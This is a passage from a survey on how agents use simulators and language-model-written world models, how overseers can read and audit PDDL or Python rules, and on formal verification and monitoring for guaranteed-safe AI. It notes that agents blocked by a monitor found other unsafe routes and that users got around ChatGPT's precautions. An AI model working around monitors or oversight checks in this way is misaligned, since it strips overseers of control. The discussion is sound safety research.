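
*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) examines what agents do when they have optional access to a simulator they did not write. For tasks that involved acting, such as Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake and moving objects with a robot arm, the simulator was a copy of the real environment. For questions about pictures, it was Wan2.1, a model that generates video. The study therefore does not test the quality of written models, but it does show how agents treat a simulator whose predictions are correct, at least in the acting tasks.

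The team tested nine language models that can interpret images. The table gives the results of six of them, averaged over the acting tasks:

| Language model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
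| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |

Only two of the nine models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, did better on average with access to the simulator, and neither gained more than two points. On the picture questions, five models used the simulator less than 1% of the time, and GPT-5 never used it. GPT-5 also didn't run the simulator in about four-fifths of the acting tasks, so its actions in those tasks couldn't have depended on the simulator's predictions.

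Qian and colleagues estimated that agents misused the predictions at a rate of about 15%. Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others misread the results, or used the simulator only to confirm their first idea without comparing it with alternatives. In the picture questions, vague requests produced ambiguous videos, which confused the agent further. The researchers used GPT-4o to help classify these cases, so the categories depend partly on its output.

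Requiring agents to simulate before every action made performance worse. Agents that called the simulator more often also tended to fail more often, though perhaps partly because they called it more on hard tasks. None of the nine models is recent. The agents that later did well on ARC-AGI-3 used newer language models, and some had harnesses that stop a plan when a prediction fails, so they may use simulations much better.

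Lehmann and colleagues found a related problem with programs that the agents' own language models had written. In one version of Tycho, the language model playing the game decided when to ask a second agent to build or repair the program. In another, a failed check triggered the repair automatically. Automatic repair produced programs that matched the recorded transitions much more accurately, but with Claude Opus 4.8 it scored lower, at 83.07 compared with 88.49. Each version played the 25 games only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Lehmann and colleagues note that an accurate program may still have the wrong goal, and that consulting it may not improve the next action.

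### Programs used only before training

A written program can also influence an agent that never runs it. In *ProDVI*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a description of a simulated robot's sensors and joints and had it write a function that predicts the next sensor readings. They ran this function on seven million randomly generated situations and trained part of a neural network to reproduce its predictions. They then averaged the trained weights with fresh random ones and started ordinary reinforcement learning in the actual environment from the result. From then on, the agent used neither GPT-5.5 nor the program.

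On five simulated robots, this raised the average score after 250,000 steps from 1.05 to 1.33, where 1 is the score of a standard algorithm with a network of similar size. After a million steps, the scores were closer, at 1.78 and 1.85. The programs predicted very badly. With the best and worst quarters of the predictions left out, the average error ranged from 59% for a hopping robot to about 22 million percent for a humanoid. Percentage errors become enormous when the true value is close to zero. Two other programs that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same descriptions also helped, with scores of 1.19 and 1.24 after 250,000 steps.

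Liu and colleagues suggest that the programs contain some useful structure despite their errors. In most comparisons, networks that started from them learned to predict the real robots slightly better than networks that started untrained. The agent also keeps learning from real experience, so it can unlearn what the program got wrong. Lehrach's team trained a network entirely inside a written game, where it had no real experience to correct it, so mistakes in the rules could pass directly into its play.

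For these agents, the result of the dependence test depends on when someone edits the program. Changing it before training gives the network a different starting point and may affect how it eventually acts. Correcting a wrong rule in the file after training does not change how the agent acts.

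## What a person can learn by reading the model

An overseer can read a written model to understand what the rules mean, to find mistakes in them or to predict what the agent will do. Finding mistakes is the hardest. Suppose the plate-and-cup domain lacks its "exists" line. Anyone who knows a little PDDL can still understand that the robot may pick up an object if its hand is empty, and the overseer can run the planner to predict the robot's next move. But to notice the missing line, the overseer has to think of cups standing on plates, which the remaining preconditions of "pick up" don't mention.

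### Mistakes that look like correct rules

A faulty rule can look complete. The appendix to Hu and colleagues' benchmark paper contains a correct domain in which a robot unlocks doors on a grid. The "unlock" action has ten preconditions, and these are the last five:

```
(key-shape ?key ?shape) (lock-shape ?lockpos ?shape)
(at-robot ?curpos) (locked ?lockpos) (holding ?key)
```

The first line requires the key and the lock to have the same shape. If a language model left out the condition about the key's shape, any key would open any door. The action would still mention a key, a shape and the lock's shape, so a reader could easily assume that it checked whether the key matched the lock.

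Names can mislead too. In the Household domain that GPT-4 wrote for Guan and colleagues, the action for picking an object up from a piece of furniture requires `(not (object-stacked ?x))`. This looks like a rule that nothing may stand on the object. But the predicate's real meaning depends on how the other actions use it. GPT-4's "stack" action places *x* on *y* while both are on the piece of furniture *z*. The robot stops holding *x*, *y* stops being clear, and the action's other effects are:

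```
(robot-hand-empty) (object-on ?x ?z) (object-stacked ?x)
```

When the robot stacks one object on another, the predicate "object-stacked" becomes true of the object on top. The robot therefore can't use the pick-up action on a cup that sits on a plate and has to "unstack" it instead. It can, however, use pick-up to lift the plate from under the cup. Predicate names don't affect a planner's output, so renaming the predicate "p7" wouldn't change the plans. The new name might help readers, because they would have to look up what it meant instead of guessing.

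Other mistakes lie in how two actions fit together. The "stack" action doesn't record which object *x* now stands on, and "unstack" doesn't check. Suppose a cup stands on a plate and a book stands on a box, all on the same table. GPT-4's domain allows the robot to unstack the cup from the box, with these results:

| Object | In the kitchen | In GPT-4's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | Has nothing on it | Still has something on it |
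| Box | Still has the book on it | Has nothing on it |

The "unstack" action also makes the object in the robot's hand no longer "clear". The Blocksworld example in GPT-4's prompt has the same effect, which is correct there because putting a block down makes it clear again. GPT-4's "stack" action doesn't make the object clear again, so once the robot has unstacked a book and stacked it somewhere else, it can't take the book off again. A reader who checked only "unstack" against the Blocksworld example would find that the line matched and could miss the error.

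Huang and Zhang found a similar mistake in domains written by GPT models, where taking a block off a stack did not mark the block underneath as clear. The action itself works, and the mistake matters only when a later action needs the lower block to be clear.

### PDDL and Python as reading matter

The grid domain defines five actions and twelve predicates in 34 lines. Hu and colleagues left out any domain with more than 20 actions, 40 predicates or 5,000 tokens, so every domain in their benchmark is short enough to read in one sitting. Guan's Household domain, with 22 actions, would have exceeded the action limit.

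PDDL is restricted enough that a reader can answer some questions with a text search. In a basic domain like this one, an action changes only the facts listed in its effects. The predicate "locked" appears in the effects of only one action, "unlock", which makes it false, so the robot can never lock a door.

The same search in a Python program proves much less, because the code may change a value through a helper function or under another name. Here is an example constructed for illustration. It assumes that another function has already checked whether the action is legal:

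```python
def pick_up(state, item):
    new_state = state.copy()
    new_state["on"].pop(item, None)
    new_state["holding"] = item
    return new_state
```

The function changes the original state, although it appears to change only a copy. `copy()` duplicates only the outer dictionary, so the old and new states share the same record of what stands on what. When a planner tests picking up the cup, the code also removes the cup from the plate in the starting state. The planner may then treat the plate as available to pick up immediately, as if the "exists" line were missing. The function still returns the correct next state, so it can pass a replay test that loads each recorded state separately.

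Python also helps a reader because far more people know it and it can keep a rule in one place. A program can work out whether anything stands on the plate by checking the positions of the other objects. Basic PDDL needs a predicate such as "clear", which every action that moves an object has to update. GPT-4's faulty "unstack" action shows how this can go wrong. PDDL's restrictions make each line easier to understand, but a reader may have to compare several actions to check one rule.

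Programs can also contain a lot of code that has little to do with the rules, and an overseer looking for a rule about keys, for example, has to read past it. WorldCoder's program for AlfWorld has more than 250 lines, including the heating function that nothing calls. Rodionov explains that an exact replay test in ARC-AGI-3 requires the program to reconstruct the starting state and draw the screen. Trying to match every screen exactly may also lead the agent to write code for visual details that don't matter.

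### How well people find mistakes

The most direct evidence comes from the graduate students who annotated GPT-4's domains for Guan and colleagues. They separated mistakes that change what the domain does from minor ones, such as requiring an object to be "pickupable" when the robot is already holding it. Their annotations show that people can find dozens of mistakes by reading. But Guan and colleagues treated the annotations as the correct answer, so the study can't show how many mistakes the students missed.

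All the annotators had expertise in PDDL. Guan and colleagues intended the English translations for people without it, but the experiment doesn't show whether those people would have found the same mistakes. Tantakoun and colleagues mention InterPret, a system in which non-experts teach a robot predicates by giving it feedback in ordinary language, but that is a different task from noticing that a condition is missing from a finished domain. Djaffal's team has designed a procedure for human annotators but hasn't yet carried it out.

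There is even less evidence about what a person can learn by reading programs. Those written by WorldCoder, GIF-MCTS and the game-playing agent from Lehrach's team were evaluated by running them, so the results provide little information about what a reader could find.

### Language models as reviewers

*REPROMPT* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) improves a prompt by adding instructions based on earlier mistakes. After one round of training on experts' annotations for Tyreworld, the new prompt reduced the errors in Household from 52 to 23 and the faulty actions from 19 to 12. Human experts checked the new domains, and a separate language model checked whether the recorded errors had come back.

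Looking for a known error is much easier than finding a new one. Chen and colleagues report that the new prompt introduced no new errors, but this finding relies on the human experts, because the language model looked only for known ones.

Several of the remaining errors were omissions of things the description had stated. For example, the description of emptying a vacuum cleaner said that the trash can should be open if it can be opened, but the generated preconditions left this out. A reviewer can find such a mistake by comparing the two texts, but not if the description also omits the rule.

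Hu and colleagues gave a language model the harder task of finding unknown errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the domains, then human annotators and a language model independently looked for errors of meaning. The language model had a list of things to check, including whether the preconditions were complete and the effects consistent, and had to give the faulty code as evidence. Its accuracy was 55.0%. Of the domains it marked as faulty, 56.2% were faulty, and it caught 45.0% of all the faulty domains.

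These figures imply that about half the domains were faulty. The reviewer would have flagged 9 out of 20 faulty domains and 7 out of 20 sound ones, while a coin toss would have flagged about 10 of each. Agreement between the reviewer and the human annotators was only 0.10 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Such a reviewer would give an overseer almost no reassurance. When Claude's prompt included worked examples, 89 of its 101 domains had no syntax errors, but 65 of those 89 (73%) contained a semantic error. If the reviewer did equally well on these 89 domains, about 70% of the ones it approved would still be faulty.

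Newer models are probably much better at finding errors in a planning domain. In the repair test by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, the models had to find the damage in a domain before they could propose a repair. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.87 for GLM 5.2. With its highest reasoning effort, GLM 5.2 proposed 83% of the repairs needed, and 93% of its proposals were right.

More effort does not always make a model a better reviewer. When DeepSeek V4 Pro used more effort, it found 89% of the needed repairs, up from 76%, but only 61% of its proposals were right, down from 91%, so an overseer would have had to reject about four in ten. Every domain in the test had been randomly damaged, so the results don't show how often these models would report a fault in a correct domain or miss something they had left out themselves.

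### Predicting what the agent will do

Understanding every rule doesn't make the agent's behaviour easy to predict. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a chat agent for car inspections, specified with seven actions and eight variables. A planner turned these into a conversation plan with 63 nodes and 272 edges. Someone could understand the whole specification in a few minutes and still have little idea what the agent would ask after a particular answer.

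Running the planner and reading the plan is usually better than reading the model alone. It also reveals behaviour that the rules allow but nobody expected, such as a Fast Downward plan that placed a knife on a toaster. But each plan covers only one starting state and goal, and it predicts the agent's behaviour well only if the agent's actions depend on the model.

### Aids for the reader, and what they can distort

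#### Translation into plain language

The simplest aid for people who can't read PDDL is an English translation, like the one GPT-4 wrote in Guan's pipeline. But a language model might translate "not object-stacked" as "nothing is on top of the object", because that is the sensible rule. The user would then approve a rule that isn't in the domain. The risk is greater when the translator is similar to the model that wrote the domain, because it may share that model's misunderstandings.

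A fixed script could translate the conditions into English one by one, inserting the definition of each predicate. The translation would be clumsy, but the script couldn't add a sensible rule that the model lacks. It would still reproduce any mistake in the definitions and omit any precondition the model omits.

#### Testing what the user expected

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes D3WA+, a debugging tool for people who design chat agents as planning domains. If the planned conversation surprises the designer, they can lay out the one they expected on a storyboard. If they give a complete sequence, the tool tries it in the model and shows where it fails.

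Like a test with known plans, this can expose rules that are too strict but not the missing "exists" line.

The tool's explanations also assume that the user's idea of the domain is a less detailed version of the domain in the file. That suits a designer who has forgotten a detail, but not someone who knows that cups fall off plates but finds no such rule in the domain. An explanation could make that person doubt their own understanding when they should be correcting the domain.

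#### Model reconciliation

Model reconciliation tells the user only where their model of the task differs from the agent's in a way that matters to the plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) defines it using two models: the agent's own, M_R, and the human's approximation of it, M_H. Suppose π is a plan that is optimal in M_R but looks wrong to the human. An explanation is a set of changes E such that

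π is also optimal in M_H + E

and the agent looks for a small set. In the plate-and-cup example, the human thinks that the robot can't lift a plate with something on it, while the agent's model lacks this rule. The plan is to pick up the plate at once. E then contains one change, which is to delete the human's extra precondition.

This explanation could help an overseer a great deal, because it consists of the mistake they need to find. But it presents the mistake as a correction to the human's understanding, so the overseer has to treat it as information about the agent's model, which may be wrong, and not about plates.

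The method also leaves out any difference that doesn't affect the plan. If neither the human nor the agent knows that the plate is glued to the table, there is no difference to report. The agent also needs an estimate of what the human thinks. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which one explanation works for several possible human models.

Several explanations may be equally small, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value formally equivalent explanations differently. The agent's choice of explanation could therefore affect the impression a person is left with. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that a person's accepting the plan does not show that the person and the agent now agree about the rules.

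The user studies tested explanations with maps rather than PDDL. In the first experiment of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), students played the agent and explained 12 plans to a teammate with a faulty map by marking changes on it. This tested whether people naturally explain plans this way. A separate experiment tested whether the explanations worked, and *The Emerging Landscape* reports that participants could use such explanations to judge the plans correctly. A blocked corridor on a map is much easier to see than a missing precondition, so the results may not apply to someone reading a domain file.

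#### Comparing versions

Comparing two versions of a model saves an overseer from rereading the parts that haven't changed. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher describe each repair by the action, the predicate, whether the predicate is a precondition or an effect, and whether the repair adds or removes it. In a basic PDDL domain, the repair that restores the rule about the cup might read "pick-up: add 'clear' as a precondition". They argue that a repair also serves as an explanation, because it shows why a plan failed and what would have made it work.

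However, comparing two versions of a model draws attention to what changed, and the most serious mistake may be in a line that was there from the start. The number of changed lines is also a poor guide to how much the changes matter. Adding "clear" as a precondition of one action could block hundreds of plans, while renaming a predicate throughout the file would change many lines without affecting any plan.

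#### Prompted simplification

Prompting a language model to simplify its program should make the program easier to read. Rodionov used such prompts to help the agent find rules that would hold in new situations. The later experiment measured scores and did not test how well people understood the programs.

Simplifying a program can make weak evidence look stronger. Suppose a program has separate rules for a red key and a blue key, each based on something the agent has seen, and the language model combines them into a rule that any key opens the door of its own colour. The new rule is shorter and may well be right, but it also covers green keys, which the agent has never tried. An overseer who reads only the new version can't see that the evidence came from two colours.

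Rodionov also warns that simplifying too early may damage a partly correct model. Each simplification may rewrite much of the program, which makes it harder to compare with the previous version.

### Whether to read the model or the plans

Guan and colleagues argue that correcting a model takes less work than correcting plans. A person who checks a plan already has to keep the rules for each action in mind, so reading those rules directly should be no harder. A correction to the model also applies to every later plan, whereas an agent that writes its own plans may need the same feedback repeatedly.

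The argument is convincing for mistakes that someone has found. But a mistake the overseer misses also affects every later plan, and by then the overseer may have stopped checking plans. Plans can also reveal problems that are easy to miss in the rules. A person who reads "pick up the plate" while looking at a plate with a cup on it is much more likely to notice the problem than someone reading a general rule about items. An overseer therefore has good reason to look at a few plans even after approving the model.

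A sceptic can also object that the text describes the environment, not the language model's reasons for writing it. If a planner chooses every action, the domain can show that the robot moves the cup first because it can pick up the plate only when nothing stands on it. But if that precondition is missing, the domain can't show why the language model omitted it. The model may have misread the prompt, failed to account for stacked objects or treated the rule as unnecessary. Knowing the reason would help an overseer guess where else the domain is wrong, but the domain would look the same whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

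If a planner uses only the written domain to choose actions, an overseer can check the rules without knowing why the language model wrote them. But if the language model also chooses the actions, as in Schema, it may act on assumptions that it never wrote into the program, and the overseer won't find those by reading the program.

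## Proving that a plan is safe according to a written model

When the rules of an environment are written in a formal language, an overseer can read them and also use a program to check a plan, or every state the agent could reach, against a stated safety rule. Nobody can do this with a language model that predicts the next state itself. Even testing it on a million situations would not guarantee what it will predict in the next one.

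In the plate-and-cup domain the robot can reach only four states, so a program can test a rule such as "the robot never holds two things" by checking each one. Larger domains have too many states for this: 30 facts already allow more than a billion combinations. A prover can instead use induction, showing that the rule holds at the start and that no action can break it if it held before. It often has to prove a slightly stronger rule for the induction to work, but the effort depends on the number of actions rather than states.

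### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made proofs of this kind the basis of a general approach to AI safety. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

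The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want such a guarantee because testing can miss serious failures. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

The AI that produces the plan doesn't have to be understandable, because only the plan has to pass the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this approach may be easier than making the AI itself understandable, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A planner can act as its own verifier by searching only for plans that reach the goal and obey the safety rule.

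The approach asks a lot of the world model. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of including too much. The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let B_W be everything that could happen in the world when the agent carries out a plan, and B_M everything that could happen according to the model. The verifier shows that everything in B_M obeys the safety rule. This guarantees safety in the world if

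B_W ⊆ B_M

A plan proved safe may still be unsafe if the model leaves out an outcome that can happen, whereas including an impossible outcome only makes the proof harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
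| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the safety rule has to hold in every possible world |

They consider programs written by language models a promising source of world models, because AI does most of the work of building them and people may be able to read the result. Such a program could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect its main weakness to be predictive accuracy.

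The programs they have in mind also represent uncertainty. Most of the planning domains and simulators described so far give each action a single, certain outcome, so a verifier cannot distinguish a tested rule from a guess. Level 3 is also harder to reach than it sounds, because even expert readers like those in Guan's work may miss mistakes.

### A valid proof and a broken cup

Suppose the safety rule is that the cup never falls. To express it, someone adds a predicate "fallen" to the plate-and-cup domain, false of both objects at the start. No action makes it true, which is reasonable as long as the robot lifts only objects with nothing on them. But the language model that wrote the domain left out the "exists" line, so the planner proposes picking up the plate at once. A verifier can prove that this plan is safe:

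| Step of the proof | Justification in the files | Is it true in the kitchen? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At the start, the cup has not fallen. | The initial state | Yes |
| 2. The robot may pick up the plate. | Its hand is empty, and "pick up" has no other precondition | No, the cup is standing on it |
| 3. Picking up the plate does not make the cup fall. | "Fallen" is not among the effects | No |
| 4. After the plan, the cup has not fallen. | Steps 1 to 3 | No |

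Step 2 succeeds only because the "exists" line is missing. With that line, the verifier would have to show that nothing stands on the plate, and the proof would fail because the initial state contains on(cup, plate). Step 3 is wrong as a result. Its list of effects is correct for an empty plate, and the precondition was supposed to restrict the action to that case.

The proof contains no logical error, so a second verifier would accept it too. Checking every reachable state wouldn't reveal the fault either. The faulty domain has five reachable states, the original four and one in which the robot holds the plate with the cup still on it. "Fallen" is false in all five, so the program would certify that no plan of any length can make the cup fall.

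### Safety measures that favour the wrong action

As Djaffal and colleagues point out, some safety measures don't need a list of forbidden events, but a program still has to calculate them from the model. For example, an agent might prefer actions it can undo, keep as many future states reachable as possible, or preserve people's power to influence what happens (empowerment).

In the faulty domain, putting the plate down after lifting it restores the initial state, with the cup still on the plate, so all five states remain reachable. If the robot takes the cup off first, only three states remain reachable, because "put down" leaves objects on the table and the robot can never stack the cup on the plate again. An agent that valued reversibility or reachability would therefore prefer to lift the plate first, which breaks the cup. Measuring empowerment wouldn't help, because the domain contains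 no person who might want to drink from the cup.

Such errors are a practical concern because only about a fifth of the valid game models that Djaffal's team tested matched their references exactly.

### Whether the world is too complex

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. In the kitchen example, the first problem is a missing precondition and the second is a camera that misses the cup. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology required for one kind of proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

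Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1%, that is 97% for three steps but 37% for a hundred. Finding ε is the harder problem, because planners tend to produce plans that rely on a model's mistakes, so an error rate measured on random transitions may be far too low. The faulty domain, for example, is certain to be wrong about the one-step plan to lift the plate.

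A model can also list several possible outcomes without giving them probabilities, and the verifier then has to show that the plan is safe whichever one occurs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, because they doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate. The robot's domain could include a cautious rule that lifting an object may cause anything touching it to fall. The verifier would then reject the one-step plan, even if nobody had thought about stacking. But if the safety rule protected the plate as well as the cup, the verifier would also reject taking the cup off, because the plate is touching it, and the robot would have no provably safe first move.

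They also make two more general arguments. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make a proof based on them any stronger. The second is that an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's predictions might depend on billions of network weights that nobody can interpret, so this doesn't show that anyone could write such a model in a form a verifier can use.

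Proofs about restricted systems are easier to defend. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in certain places. Restricting the language the model is written in also helps. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that if danger depends on what a program computes, no program can examine arbitrary programs and block exactly the dangerous ones. This rules out a perfect checker for unrestricted Python, but not a cautious one that also blocks some harmless programs. The result also doesn't apply to a basic PDDL domain with a fixed list of objects, which has a finite number of states.

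### Wrong rules and false confidence

Even with a perfect world model, the safety rule may be wrong. For example, a robot can obey a rule that a cup must never fall and still crush the cup in its grip. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague term and that easily measured substitutes can stop tracking it once an AI optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. One of their remedies is a conservative specification, which forbids more than necessary.

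In the kitchen, a conservative rule could forbid the robot to hold an object with something standing on it. The verifier would then reject the faulty domain's one-step plan, because it leads to a state in which holding(plate) and on(cup, plate) are both true, and this would expose the missing precondition. The rule would also stop the robot from carrying plates with things on them, which may be an acceptable restriction. But the rule's author would have to think of stacked objects, which the domain's author failed to do. If one language model writes both the domain and the safety rule, it could easily overlook them in both.

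In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues attribute false assurance to translations that are well formed but wrong, because anything the verifier then proves applies to the wrong specification.

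In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme of that name, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the work of proving, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the faulty domain, a useful tool would draw the fifth state, in which the robot holds a plate with the cup still on top, and ask the user whether that could really happen.

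Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software didn't cover those properties, much as the robot's domain didn't cover stacked cups.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking the model while the agent acts and switching to a trustworthy backup system if there are signs that the model is wrong. A self-driving car needs such a backup because simply turning off its controller would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must stop or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period makes safety easier to prove. These measures would not prevent the first accident that reveals an error in the model.

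Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety rules on language-model agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%, but the guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that use tools to handle transactions. In most settings, those agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These figures may be unreliable, since Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, and each of those seven rests on only one or two studies.

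### What researchers have proved so far

The best-established results are about software. About a decade ago, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which built formally verified components for real vehicles. Ammann reports that components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter. The proofs covered what the code does but not the weather or the pilot, and the effort they took grew quickly with the size of the system.

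Max Tegmark describes a much smaller example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network had learned to add numbers, and an automated tool extracted its method as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing and verifying programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The proof doesn't require a world model because addition has an exact definition.

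The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave £59 million to the Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings, such as energy networks and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs against a world model. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop methods for providing quantitative guarantees.

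ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid for specialised AI models, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to pay for specialised ones. ARIA later dropped the second funding round for physical applications, though existing projects could continue. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

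SAILS, one of the physical projects, deals with the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The page reports no safety proof based on these models.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices, as well as systems for containing AI agents. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which announced the call for proposals, says projects will run in eight-week sprints so teams can keep adjusting their goals. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration, to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.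 ARIA's page on the eight projects does not list a finished proof. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

This change avoids part of the problem with the cup. A firewall's behaviour depends mostly on code and network messages, which people have already defined exactly, so there is less room for error in a world model. But a proof about a firewall does little to establish whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety, partly because he thinks a world restricted to such tools would lose out to one with generally capable AI. ARIA argues that secure infrastructure would make society more resilient to attacks that use AI.

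Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for a language-model agent's plans over a whole task. Later work may have changed this.
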